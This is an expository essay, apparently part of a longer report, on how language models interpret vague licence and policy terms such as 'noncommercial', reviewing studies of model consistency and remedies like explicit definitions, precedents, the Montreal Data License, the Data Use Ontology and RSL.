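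Doubt about whether a term is enforceable affects what happens to someone who breaks it, not whether the term covers a use. It matters here only because it can reduce the harm from a wrongful use. If it halved that harm in the earlier example, the expected harm of allowing the use would be 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, slightly less than the 0.7 for refusing, so the model should allow the use instead of refusing. But the harm would fall that much only if it consisted largely of legal risk to the user, because any loss to the rule-giver is just as large if no court would compensate it.

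An adviser can explain both points and leave the decision to the user. An agent shouldn't decide alone to break a term that its user has never seen. For a gatekeeper, enforceability hardly matters, because an operator's "personal use only" is an instruction to the model and doesn't depend on a contract with the user. OpenAI gives text from web pages no authority over a model by default, so a licence that an agent finds on a web page isn't an instruction it must follow. The agent should still take the licence into account, because it affects the user's legal position and the rights of whoever made the work. A model that judges compliance should leave enforceability out of its verdict, since someone can break a term that no court would enforce.

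## How consistently do models apply vague rules, and what reduces their disagreement?

An interpretive convention is of little use if models apply it inconsistently. If the wildlife charity asks two models about its £3 booklet, and one approves the plan while the other objects, the charity's decision depends on which model it happened to use. The same problem arises if a single model changes its answer when the question is phrased differently.

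### Licences and insurance policies

The most direct test would give models a licence and a list of uses, and compare their verdicts with those of licensors, users and lawyers. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) covers an earlier step, extracting what a licence permits. A language model reads the whole licence and lists the acts mentioned, such as distribution, each with a label ("can", "cannot" or "must") and the sentence that supports it. If an act gets conflicting labels, a second step repairs the list. The researchers ran this system on four models of the GPT-4o generation: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max.

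Conflicting labels are a particular risk with the NC term because it permits copying for some purposes but not others, so "can copy" and "cannot copy" are both partly right. Several of the real licence conflicts in the paper also involve this term. For example, two open-source projects carried the Apache licence, which allows commercial use, although each relied on something under an NC licence. A model that catches such mismatches would help with chains like the one from MS MARCO to NV-Embed-v2. But labelling commercial use "cannot" doesn't define which uses are commercial. The charity already knows that it may not use the photographs commercially, and wants to know whether selling at cost counts.

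Insurance disputes are a closer analogy, because someone has to decide whether an ordinary word in a contract covers particular facts. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) gave models 138 such cases, each with a definition from a policy and a description of a loss. The models had to decide whether the policy covered the loss, based on how ordinary speakers would understand a key word. For example, they had to decide whether a satnav damaged in a car accident was a car "accessory". An earlier study had put the same cases to more than 1,300 Americans, with about 30 answers per case, so the team could compare the models with people.

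The 15 models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 and 2024 versions of Llama. Six of them barely responded to the facts, each giving the same answer in at least 92% of the 138 cases, and three of those gave it in every case. A model that always answers "covered" is perfectly consistent and would match the majority of people in 61% of these cases, so neither its consistency nor its score would show that its answer didn't depend on the facts.

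The team also asked about each case in nine ways. They reversed "yes or no", added a "not", asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and offered the answers as options A and B. Across 15 models and 138 cases, the verdict stayed the same under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and case. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether you disagree that John is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time.

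The share of "covered" verdicts from Llama's 70-billion-parameter chat model changed by 46 percentage points when the team asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered, instead of whether it agreed that he was. GPT-4 was steadier. In about half of the cases, at least eight of the nine wordings produced the same verdict.

The charity could run into this without noticing, since "may we sell this booklet?" and "would selling this booklet break the licence?" are both natural questions. Someone who wants a particular answer could also keep rewording the question until they get it, which the researchers call "prompt shopping".

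The team compared the strength of each model's preference for "covered" with the share of people who chose it. They measured the match with R², the proportion of the variation in people's answers that a straight-line fit to the model's preferences explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. GPT-4 had the highest R², 0.60, and reached it only with the plainest wording. Even when the team used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for GPT-4, it matched the majority's verdict in 83% of cases.

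In one of the misses, a sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint leaked through the floor. Her insurance policy covered a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of people did. GPT-4 may have gone by the purpose of the cover while people went by the wording, or it may have been wrong.

The models in this study are now old. In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) summarise the study, which Schneider co-wrote, and a later one. They report that leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but still sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to choose yes or no. They think such a model is probably most useful to a judge as a source of arguments for and against a reading.

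### One rule, five models

Rewording the question tests how consistent one model is. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests whether different models interpret the same rule alike. It takes 56 principles from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude's training, and rewrites each as a rule, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Most of these rules are vaguer than a typical permission, and they govern what a model writes rather than what a person may do with a photograph, so the results are evidence about vague wording in general rather than about permissions in particular.

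The researchers took 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They asked five open models from 2024 and early 2025 (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) whether the chatbot's reply complied with a given rule. All five models judged 1,000 conversations under all 56 rules, then the full 5,000 under the five rules they had disagreed on most.

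The study measures disagreement by entropy, which depends on how evenly the verdicts split. If *p* is the share of judges who give a particular verdict, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. Suppose five models judge the charity's booklet, and four call it noncommercial while one calls it commercial. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. If all five agree it is 0, and if they split three to two it is 0.97. An even split would give the maximum of 1, which five judges can't reach.

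A single dissenting model therefore raises the entropy to most of its maximum. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the majority gives, so it would still be 0.72 if four models called the booklet commercial. It doesn't measure accuracy either, because five models that make the same mistake have an entropy of zero.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most often on a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", which split the panel in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. If both figures describe the same conversations, the panel divided three to two in about half of all cases, so a single outlier can't explain the result.

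That rule caused trouble because it is unclear how to apply it when equality doesn't come up. If someone asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe, the reply probably won't mention equality. One judge might mark the reply as failing to "clearly recognize" the right, while another marks it as acceptable. The panel disagreed on even the least disputed rules in more than a fifth of the conversations.

He and colleagues also tested how models interpret a rule without guidance. They collected each model's verdict with no instruction on how to read the rule, then with an instruction to follow the ordinary meaning of the words strictly (a narrow reading), and then with an instruction to serve the rule's purpose (a broad reading). Where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, the team checked which one the unguided verdict matched. On average, all five models favoured the broad reading, but this varied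 by rule. They favoured it overwhelmingly for a rule about existential risks to humanity, while most favoured the narrow reading for a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions.

A reading by purpose could either allow or forbid the charity's booklet, so "broad" doesn't mean lenient here, and the result doesn't show whether models tend to be too strict or too loose with permissions. It does suggest that when a rule-giver specifies no method, models will often read the rule by its purpose and decide for themselves what that purpose was.

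### How much of the agreement is luck?

Stronger models also disagree, even when given longer and more detailed rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of mid-2025 OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked them to judge whether replies from OpenAI's own models were compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Across 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1% to be non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

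Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the replies, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. These rates are less impressive than they look because the models would sometimes agree by chance. Two people who toss coins to reach yes-or-no verdicts will agree half the time.

Fleiss' kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the judges achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

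κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

A is the average agreement between pairs of judges, here 72.2%. C is the agreement expected if the judges flagged replies at random, at the panel's overall rate. The three models flagged 40% of replies on average, so two random verdicts would both be flags 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both be passes 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), which makes C 52%. Kappa is then (0.722 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.42, the figure Zhang and colleagues report. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually describe 0.42 as moderate agreement.

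The figures don't suggest that Claude was simply stricter than the other models, so a different threshold probably wouldn't fix most of the problem. Claude flagged 12.6 percentage points more replies than o3, but the two disagreed on 32.5% of them. Of all 5,000 replies, Claude must therefore have flagged about 22.5% that o3 passed, and o3 must have flagged about 10% that Claude passed.

The paper's examples fit this pattern. A parent asked an OpenAI model for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 accepted this because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. In another case, a user asked "for educational purposes" how a bank scores loan applications, and the reply gave a simplified example. Claude accepted the reply, partly because it served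 legitimate learning, while o3 objected that it gave financial advice without a disclaimer. After checking such cases, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the document rather than from oversights.

The team deliberately generated hard scenarios that forced a choice between two values. Everyday requests would probably produce much more agreement. But borderline uses of a licence are hard in a similar way, so the disagreement reflected in a kappa of 0.42 seems more likely to recur with the charity's booklet than with a shop that sells NC posters.

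### When one model disagrees with itself

Differences between models account for only part of the disagreement. He and colleagues had each judge always give its most probable answer, which removes most of the random variation that users see in practice. Clifford, Amir and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement remains when the model stays the same in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026).

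The data consisted of pairs of chatbot replies, each labelled with the preferable reply. A model first proposed principles that might explain the choices, such as a preference for concise answers. For each new pair, a model then decided whether each principle was relevant and, if so, which reply it favoured. The team used six models, from GPT-4o to the small GPT-5.4 models of 2026.

When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 72% of the time. When the same model judged the same pairs again, it agreed with its own earlier verdict 80.5% of the time. Different models do read the principles differently, as the researchers say, but most of the inconsistency appears even with a single model, since rerunning it changed about 20% of the verdicts and using a different model changed about 28%. If the charity gets a different verdict after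 switching chatbots, it might well have got a different verdict by asking the first chatbot twice.

A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them into one decision. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the principles and chose a reply with a program that counted which reply more of the principles favoured. Given the same principles, the two methods chose the same reply only 73% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The language model was somewhat better at predicting the recorded preferences (64.5% against 60.7%). The researchers attribute this partly to its freedom to fill gaps with its own preferences, which makes the list a less complete explanation of the result.

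Permissions have the same weakness. The focus groups in the Creative Commons survey largely agreed on nine factors that make a use commercial, but not on how much each one counts. Two models given those factors as a checklist could both consider every one and still reach different verdicts on the charity.

### Telling models how to read

If models disagree partly because they use different methods of interpretation, giving them all the same method should reduce the disagreement. He et al. tried this with twelve strategies, mostly adapted from principles that American judges use to interpret statutes. Besides the narrow and broad readings, the strategies included "negative implication" (whatever a rule doesn't list was deliberately left out), "surplus meaning" (every word adds something), and "omitted case" (a rule shouldn't be extended to situations it doesn't address).

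All five judges received the same strategy and judged the same 5,000 conversations again. The table shows average entropy for the five most disputed rules, first without a strategy and then with the strategies that produced the least and the most disagreement.

| The response must… | No strategy | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
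| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies tied) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad; harmonising the parts) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonising the parts) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

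Almost every strategy reduced disagreement, but none was best for all the rules. Negative implication worked best for equality and human control, and worst for assumptions about the user. The narrow reading hardly helped with equality. An operator who told every model to "follow the plain words" might therefore get more consistency on some permissions and almost no improvement on others.

The improvement was also modest. A panel would have an average entropy of 0.55 if it split four to one in about three quarters of the conversations and agreed in the rest. Part of the gain may not come from the strategies, because only the prompt that introduced them warned the judges that many rules contain ambiguities.

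Average disagreement can also fall even when a strategy creates new disagreements. For the rule about humanity's benefit, every strategy lowered the average because the judges had initially been divided on most of the conversations. But the strategies often split the judges on conversations where they had agreed. He and colleagues compared the average fall in entropy on disputed conversations with the average rise on settled ones, and for this rule the fall was larger only with "surplus meaning". This matters more for ordinary permissions, where most uses are clear. An instruction that reduces disagreement about a borderline use, such as the charity's booklet, isn't worth adding if it makes models disagree about a clear one, such as the shop that sells posters.

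The test measures whether models agree, so we can't use it to decide which strategy is right for a licence. It shows only that once a rule-giver has chosen a convention for other reasons, stating it will probably make models' verdicts somewhat more uniform.

### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy He and colleagues tried was to change the rule and leave the method of interpretation open. They had a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, read each rule under all twelve strategies, to imitate twelve people with different habits. For the five rules on which these readings disagreed most, a smaller model proposed new wordings, and the team looked for those that made the readings agree.

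One version of the method prompts the smaller model with a rule and three conversations that caused disagreement, and the model writes ten revisions of the rule. The program keeps the revision with the lowest entropy and repeats the process until the improvement is negligible. The other version trains the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with four fifths of the reward based on agreement between the readings and one fifth on staying close to the original text.

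The best revisions sharply reduced entropy on the 5,000 test conversations. Changing "Minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered the average from 0.413 to 0.033. With twelve readings per conversation, the average would be 0.413 if exactly one reading differed from the other eleven in every conversation, and 0.033 if that happened in only about one conversation in twelve. For the other four rules, entropy started between 0.265 and 0.345 and ended between 0.016 and 0.096.

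These figures come from twelve readings by one model. The charity's problem is that five different models disagree, and the figures don't show that the new wording would make them agree.

Some of the agreement also came from changing what the rule required. The original rule about cruelty said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revision said that it must "not promote or condone" them. Readers could disagree about whether a soup recipe met the original rule, since it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly meets the revised one. The revision settles thousands of conversations unrelated to cruelty because responses no longer have to oppose it, only avoid approving of it. Anthropic may have originally intended this weaker requirement.

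The researchers asked seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning. For each of the five best revisions, a majority thought the meaning had mostly stayed the same. The prompting method's revisions passed this check for only one rule out of five. It turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that teaches positive behaviour. The new rule is clear, since nearly anyone can check whether a reply contains a song, but it has almost nothing to do with long-term risks.

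A licensor could make a rule clearer but prohibit uses it meant to allow. "No use by anyone who receives money" would be easier to apply than the NC term, but it would stop a salaried teacher from using a worksheet. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revision preserves the rule-maker's intent, and they recommend that people review the results. They also note that they chose the twelve strategies ad hoc, tested only WildChat conversations and set aside the reasons a rule-maker may want ambiguity.

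Clifford and colleagues had more limited success with rewriting. Their program discarded weak principles early and revised middling ones based on where they had worked and failed. Agreement between the language model and the vote count rose from 73% to 78%. Agreement between different models on which reply a principle favoured rose only from 72% to 73%, and their agreement on whether a principle was relevant fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the new principles were less ambiguous but more complex, which the weakest model handled badly.

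### Rulings on the hard cases

A rule-maker can also keep the category and decide its difficult cases one by one. Disagreement between models may help locate these cases. Zhang and colleagues found that all five of OpenAI's models failed the compliance check in 9.7% of scenarios where their answers differed widely, compared with 0.7% of scenarios where their answers were similar. Since OpenAI had trained all five models to follow the same document, the researchers treat wide disagreement as a sign that the document is contradictory or unclear at that point.

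Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, built a procedure around that idea at the technology company Cisco. They run models from several vendors on the same conversations and trace each disagreement to the part of the definition that caused it. An AI model then drafts an amendment, and a person decides whether to accept it. The resulting definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long and includes required elements, exclusions and worked examples.

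They tested it on six models, most of them from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model labelled WildChat conversations for three categories (harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime), once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full document. On whether a user intended harassment, GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed in 24 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and in one with the document. The largest proportional improvement was for GPT-5.4 Mini, whose disagreements with Opus fell by a factor of 57, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. For hate speech the gains were often small, because the short definition already worked well.

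The starting disagreement rate of 2.4% isn't comparable to the much larger disagreements in Zhang and colleagues' study, because few ordinary conversations come anywhere near harassment, so models agree about most of them automatically. Suppose, for illustration, that each model flagged 2% of the conversations. A disagreement rate of 2.4% would then mean a kappa of only about 0.39, much like the figure for OpenAI's Model Spec, while a rate of 0.1% would mean about 0.97. The improvement therefore matters even though the models agreed on nearly everything from the start.

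The authors attribute much of the gain to explicit exclusions, for example of fiction with no real target and of abuse directed at the AI itself. Something similar happened with the rule about cruelty, since a narrower category leaves less room for disagreement. But a person at Cisco approved each exclusion, whereas the revised rules in He and colleagues' experiment came from a program that optimized for agreement.

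Human annotators applied the long documents less consistently than models did. Berlin and Swanda compared three annotators with three models on 392 test conversations, all using the full text. For non-violent crime, the annotators failed to reach a unanimous decision on 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the models. The gap was much smaller for harassment, at 4.3% and 3.8%. Annotators sometimes filed a conversation under a neighbouring category and stopped there, or reacted to a death threat without checking whether it had a real target, which the document required them to do.

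Smaller models made a similar mistake. When GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus, Nano had nearly always flagged something that Opus had not, often because it matched an alarming word and ignored the exclusion that followed. A licensor who writes a long definition therefore can't assume that every model will apply all of it.

The leading models still disagreed 191 times under the full documents. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of these cases and found that most were genuinely ambiguous, with each model citing a different but real provision. A slur in an educational discussion, for instance, could fall under the rule about slurs or under the exclusion for education. The documents also used labels such as "high" or "moderate" to tell models how cautious to be when in doubt, but these labels were vague too, and models understood them differently. Berlin and Swanda didn't run each model repeatedly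 or test whether the method works outside content moderation. They also wrote the documents for their own product, and a photographer licensing one picture is unlikely to write a 300-line document.

Courts also provide rulings on hard cases, and a model can apply one if it has the text. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The legal question was whether someone who helps an army is guilty of aiding its crimes only if they specifically directed the help towards those crimes. Some versions of the file contained a precedent that required this, and others contained one that didn't. The file also described the defendant as either remorseful or contemptuous of the court. GPT-4o followed whichever precedent it was given, and the description of the defendant didn't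 affect its decisions. The human judges gave precedent less weight and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. Tests on many other models largely confirmed the result.

The precedent in that experiment settled the exact question in dispute. The FedEx judgment does the same for the copy shop that prints NC worksheets for a school, and a model given the text would probably apply it reliably. But the judgment contains only a passing remark about selling copies, so models could reasonably disagree about how much weight to give that remark when judging the charity's sale at cost.

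## Can definitions, examples or codes replace the vague word?

A photographer who worries about how models will interpret "noncommercial" can act before a court rules on it. She can name the acts she allows, publish her decisions on doubtful cases, use a code with a fixed definition, or check who people are before she gives them access. Each option takes her more work at the start but reduces how much the reader has to guess later.

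### Naming the rights

Benjamin and colleagues argued that nobody could work out what a ban on commercial use meant, then wrote the Montreal Data License. Under this license, the owner of a dataset grants or withholds ten separate rights rather than giving general permission to "use" the data.

Four of them concern the data itself. A licensee may access it (view, download and evaluate it), label it, distribute it, or "represent" it, which means turning it into a substitute that has the same effect as the original. The other six concern models the licensee trains on the data. The table explains them using the paper's example, a dataset of past share trades.

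| Right | What the licensee may do | With the share trades |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Train models to compare them, but not reuse the trained models | Find out which trading model predicts best, then delete what it learned |
| Research | Create and improve models, but use them only for research on the same terms | Experiment, without making trades or giving investment advice |
| Publish | Release those models to others, who may only do research or publish with them | Post a model online under the same restrictions |
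| Internal use | Use a model's output for any purpose inside the organisation | Trade with the firm's own money |
| Output commercialization | Give others the output, or use it for their benefit | Sell predictions, or trade with clients' money |
| Model commercialization | Give others the model itself, or build it into a product | Sell copies of the model |

The two "commercialization" rights depend on whether anyone outside the organisation receives or benefits from the output or the model, not on money. A charity that gives farmers free flood forecasts therefore needs the right to output commercialization, while a fund that profits from trading its own money needs only the right to internal use. An AI model that relied on the names alone would get both cases wrong. With the definitions, it mostly has to find out who receives what, which is usually easier than establishing someone's motives.

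A company researcher who trains a model on a research-only dataset and publishes a paper needs the research right, plus the publish right if she also releases the model. It doesn't matter that she works for a company, because Benjamin and colleagues designed the rights to apply to everyone in the same way. If a colleague later uses her model to sort the company's own mail, the company needs the internal use right. If the company sells a sorting service, it needs the output commercialization right. Because these rights are separate, nobody has to decide whether, or when, the original research became commercial.

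The company-funded university laboratory could give its model to the sponsor under the publish right, but the sponsor could then use it only for research or publication. The university's patent office would face the same limit. Benjamin and colleagues count this as an advantage over licences for "academic" use, which leave the patent office to guess whether its use is allowed. The restriction also stays the same when a model is passed on. If Microsoft had released MS MARCO on these terms, a developer who trained a model on it could have passed that model on only for research or publication, not for noncommercial use in general.

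It is still unclear who counts as an outsider. Benjamin and colleagues note that an owner who forbids licensees to pass the data on would also shut out their contractors, which the owner may not want. Owners can also limit use to certain organisations, but they warn that this could bring back the old problems. For example, a professor might be free to use a model in her laboratory but not in a side project with a company.

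The scheme is also less useful outside machine learning. For the wildlife charity's £3 booklet, the only relevant right is distribution, which covers giving copies away, selling them at cost and selling them for profit alike. If the photographer grants it, a bookshop can sell her pictures, but if she withholds it, the charity can't even give the booklet away. She would have to write her own condition, such as "no copy may sell for more than it cost to make". That would settle the charity's case, although people could still argue about whether salaries count as a cost.

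### Deciding examples in advance

A rule-giver can also keep the vague word and add examples. SBDI's *Guidance on the definition of non-commercial use*, from Sweden's biodiversity data infrastructure, does this for people who share and use records of plants and animals. It counts teaching in schools and colleges as noncommercial, but training courses as commercial if the provider's main business isn't education. That would settle the case of the cookery class on a cruise ship. Research is noncommercial if, for example, it is part of a postgraduate degree, or it serves the public and the results will be open to all. The company researcher's paper might qualify under the last example, but only if the reader accepts that her work serves the public.

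Examples work well for cases that closely resemble them. For other cases, somebody has to decide which example is closest, and *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) gives a three-step procedure for this. First, a program finds the past cases whose text is most similar to the new one (15 in the main experiments). A person or a language model then marks each past case as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, and as inapplicable otherwise. Finally, the decisions in the chosen precedents determine the decision in the new case, regardless of what the person or model thinks of it.

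Chen and Zhang tested this on two tasks. In one, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether a comment should stay up. In the other, 60 people rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. These raters came from two groups, people who had been targets of toxic posts and people who had only seen them. Language models did the same tasks. For comparison, other people and the same models worked from written guidelines, and the researchers checked every decision against what the community or group had decided.

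In four of the five groups, people were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more accurate with precedents than with guidelines, and models were 20.8 to 32.9 points more accurate. In the fifth, AmItheAsshole, a community where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, the gains were 3.3 points for people and 10.6 for models, small enough to be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators tolerate doubtful comments, which would leave less for precedents to improve.

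The researchers also asked people for their own verdicts after they reviewed the past cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these verdicts were no better than verdicts based on guidelines, within the margin of error. People evidently agreed that a past case applied and then decided the new one differently. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, with people's own verdicts beating those based on guidelines by 20 points. So a rule-giver who publishes examples should probably also say that readers must follow them.

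An operator that wrote "personal use only" could build a collection of decisions from its own records. It might rule that a speech for a colleague's retirement party is personal and that an email to a customer isn't, and instruct the model to follow the closest ruling. The study doesn't show whether a model would do as well if its prompt merely included the rulings as examples. Chen and Zhang couldn't test that because the past cases didn't all fit into one prompt, a limit that matters much less with current models.

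The method needs many past decisions. Accuracy levelled off at three retrieved cases in one group but was still rising at ten in another, and with very few cases there was sometimes no precedent for the right answer. A photographer who has answered two emails about her bird pictures has far too few. Creative Commons or a large photo site could pool decisions from many licensors, but the method treats every past decision as correct, and licensors disagree. If half of them object to sales at cost, the answer the charity gets would depend on whose decisions the program happened to retrieve.

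### A code for each reading

Biomedical researchers have made the most thorough attempt to replace the word "commercial". People who give samples for genetic research sign consent forms that set out what others may do with the data. When a scientist asks for the data, a data access committee compares the request with the form. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) reports that committees interpreted a ban on "commercial use" differently. Some refused all companies (the user-based reading), while others refused only commercial purposes, whatever kind of organisation was asking (the use-based reading). Two donors who signed the same words could therefore get different protection. When the wording is unclear, committees tend to share too little because they worry about liability, according to *Expediting scientific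 discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS* (Lawson).

In 2019 the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, approved a vocabulary to deal with this, the Data Use Ontology (DUO). DUO is a hierarchy of defined terms, and it had 25 of them in 2021. Some describe a permitted field, such as "general research use" or research on a particular disease. Others, called modifiers, add conditions, such as a time limit, ethics approval or a duty to publish. Every term has a permanent identifier, and its meaning is supposed to stay fixed.

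Three of the modifiers replace the phrase "no commercial use". NPU restricts data to not-for-profit organisations, NCU restricts it to noncommercial use, and NPUNCU imposes both restrictions. The table shows how they apply to four requests.

| Request | NPU | NCU | NPUNCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, academic study | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| University, developing a product to sell | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
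| Company, research with no commercial purpose | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Company, developing a product to sell | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The company researcher in the test cases could therefore use NCU data if her study has no commercial purpose, but she could not use NPU data. GA4GH confirms in a comment on the NCU term that commercial organisations may use the data "for research purposes, but not commercial purposes".

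These codes make the rule-giver choose one reading of "commercial", which removes the word's ambiguity but not its vagueness. A drug company looking for a gene that causes a disease is doing research and also taking the first step towards a drug, and NCU doesn't specify where the commercial purpose begins. Lawson and colleagues explain that DUO deliberately doesn't break "profit" down into parts, because a vocabulary for every possible combination of conditions would never stop growing.

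The ambiguity can also return when someone paraphrases the code. EGA's *Data Use Ontology*, a guide from the European Genome-phenome Archive, explains NCU as a limit to "not-for-profit use". Australian BioCommons' *DUO Codes* explains it as a limit to "non-commercial entities", such as academic institutions or public health agencies. The company researcher would get access under the European explanation but not under the Australian one. GA4GH's comment supports the European version, so an AI model that had learned NCU from the Australian guide would apply it wrongly every time. The model should look up the official definition, which takes seconds because each code has its own identifier.

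### How a program matches the codes

Once both the dataset and the request have codes, a program can compare them. The Broad Institute, an American research centre, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to do this. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, describe how it works in outline, but the published documentation leaves out many details. Pandit and Esteves, in *Enhancing Data Use Ontology (DUO) for Health-Data Sharing*, reconstructed a full procedure. Put together, the process runs roughly like this:

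1. Someone tags the dataset with the DUO terms that match its consent form.
2. The researcher describes the planned study in DUO terms.
3. The program checks the dataset's prohibitions. If the request overlaps with any of them, it fails.
4. The program checks the permissions. The request fails unless it falls entirely within them.
5. If the request has passed every check, the program suggests approval, and the committee makes the decision.

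The hierarchy matters in the fourth step. Biomedical research is a kind of general research, so a request for biomedical research fits a dataset that is open to general research. A request for general research doesn't fit a dataset limited to biomedical research, because the work might not be biomedical. In an example from Pandit and Esteves, a request to use a dataset across Europe fails if the dataset permits use only in Spain, because most of Europe lies outside the permission. The request also fails if the dataset prohibits use in Spain, because Spain is part of Europe.

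Suppose the company researcher wants to study melanoma, and the dataset permits biomedical research with the NCU modifier. Melanoma research is a kind of biomedical research, so the permission covers it. She has described her purpose as noncommercial, so the prohibition doesn't apply, and the program suggests approval. If the dataset had the NPU modifier instead, the program would suggest refusal simply because she works for a company. In both cases, the program only compares the boxes she ticked with those someone ticked for the dataset, without checking whether her purpose really is noncommercial.

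### Why perfect agreement proves less than it seems

Lawson and colleagues report that DUO covered about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets that researchers examined. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that the program's decision matched the human committee's on all 51 access requests compared.

Fifty-one requests are too few to rule out a disagreement rate of a few per cent. A program that disagreed with committees about 6% of the time would still have roughly a 4% chance of getting through all 51 without a disagreement. Australian BioCommons reports a lower figure from testing, with agreement of over 90%.

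A larger problem is that before the program could compare anything, people had to interpret the wording of the consent form and the request and turn it into codes. Suppose an old form bans "commercial use", and one curator tags the dataset NPU while another tags an identical dataset NCU. The program would then refuse the company researcher the first dataset and offer her the second. A committee working from the same codes would reach the same decisions, but that agreement wouldn't show which code the donors would have chosen.

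Similarly, the 96% figure shows that DUO nearly always had a suitable term, but not that two people would pick the same one. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that translating old forms into DUO may produce variable results. Terra's *Ontology and automation* gives this as the reason DUOS has the committee check the coding as well as the match.

A language model could do the translating, but it would still have to work out what "commercial use" meant on the form. The better solution is to avoid translation. GA4GH has approved model clauses for consent forms that correspond to DUO terms, so donors agree to a particular reading from the start. A photographer could do the same by choosing between "no companies" and "no commercial purposes" when she uploads a picture. This may be the most useful practice licensors can borrow from DUO, and it doesn't require any software.

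By February 2021, institutions had tagged more than 200,000 datasets with DUO terms, but 203,900 of them came from one Japanese biobank network, which counts each sample as a dataset. All other sources contributed about 2,500.

Committee members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* unanimously rejected full automation and wanted to keep the final decision. Some doubted that a program could judge sensitive reuses of data, because they thought this required knowing the culture and circumstances in which researchers had collected it. One said their committee includes members of the community partly to raise concerns that go beyond the science. A study might comply with every code and still upset the people who gave the samples.

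### Codes on websites, and labels that are wrong

Publishers have begun to attach codes to websites for AI companies to read. In one format, Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a publisher puts its terms in a machine-readable file. RSL Standard's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 0.9 Specification*, a draft from September 2025, has separate elements for permitted uses, prohibited uses and payment. The final technical standards followed on 10 December 2025, according to *Really Simple Licensing (RSL)*, an entry in an online guide to data licences.

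In one of the RSL Standard's examples, a publisher prohibits the use "ai-all". This bars AI systems from using the site for anything from training to search summaries, but still lets search engines index and link to it. An agent can obey this ban without considering anyone's motives. But the ban applies equally to a university's study of old newspapers and a company's chatbot.

A publisher that wants finer distinctions can have the file point to a separate licence. RSL Standard gives the example of a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit. Pointing to an NC licence would bring back the NC term and all its doubtful cases. Creative Commons' machine-readable code doesn't resolve them either, because it defines a prohibition on commercial use as a prohibition on "exercising rights for commercial purposes". A program can use this to detect a restriction, but not to decide whether it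 covers the charity's booklet.

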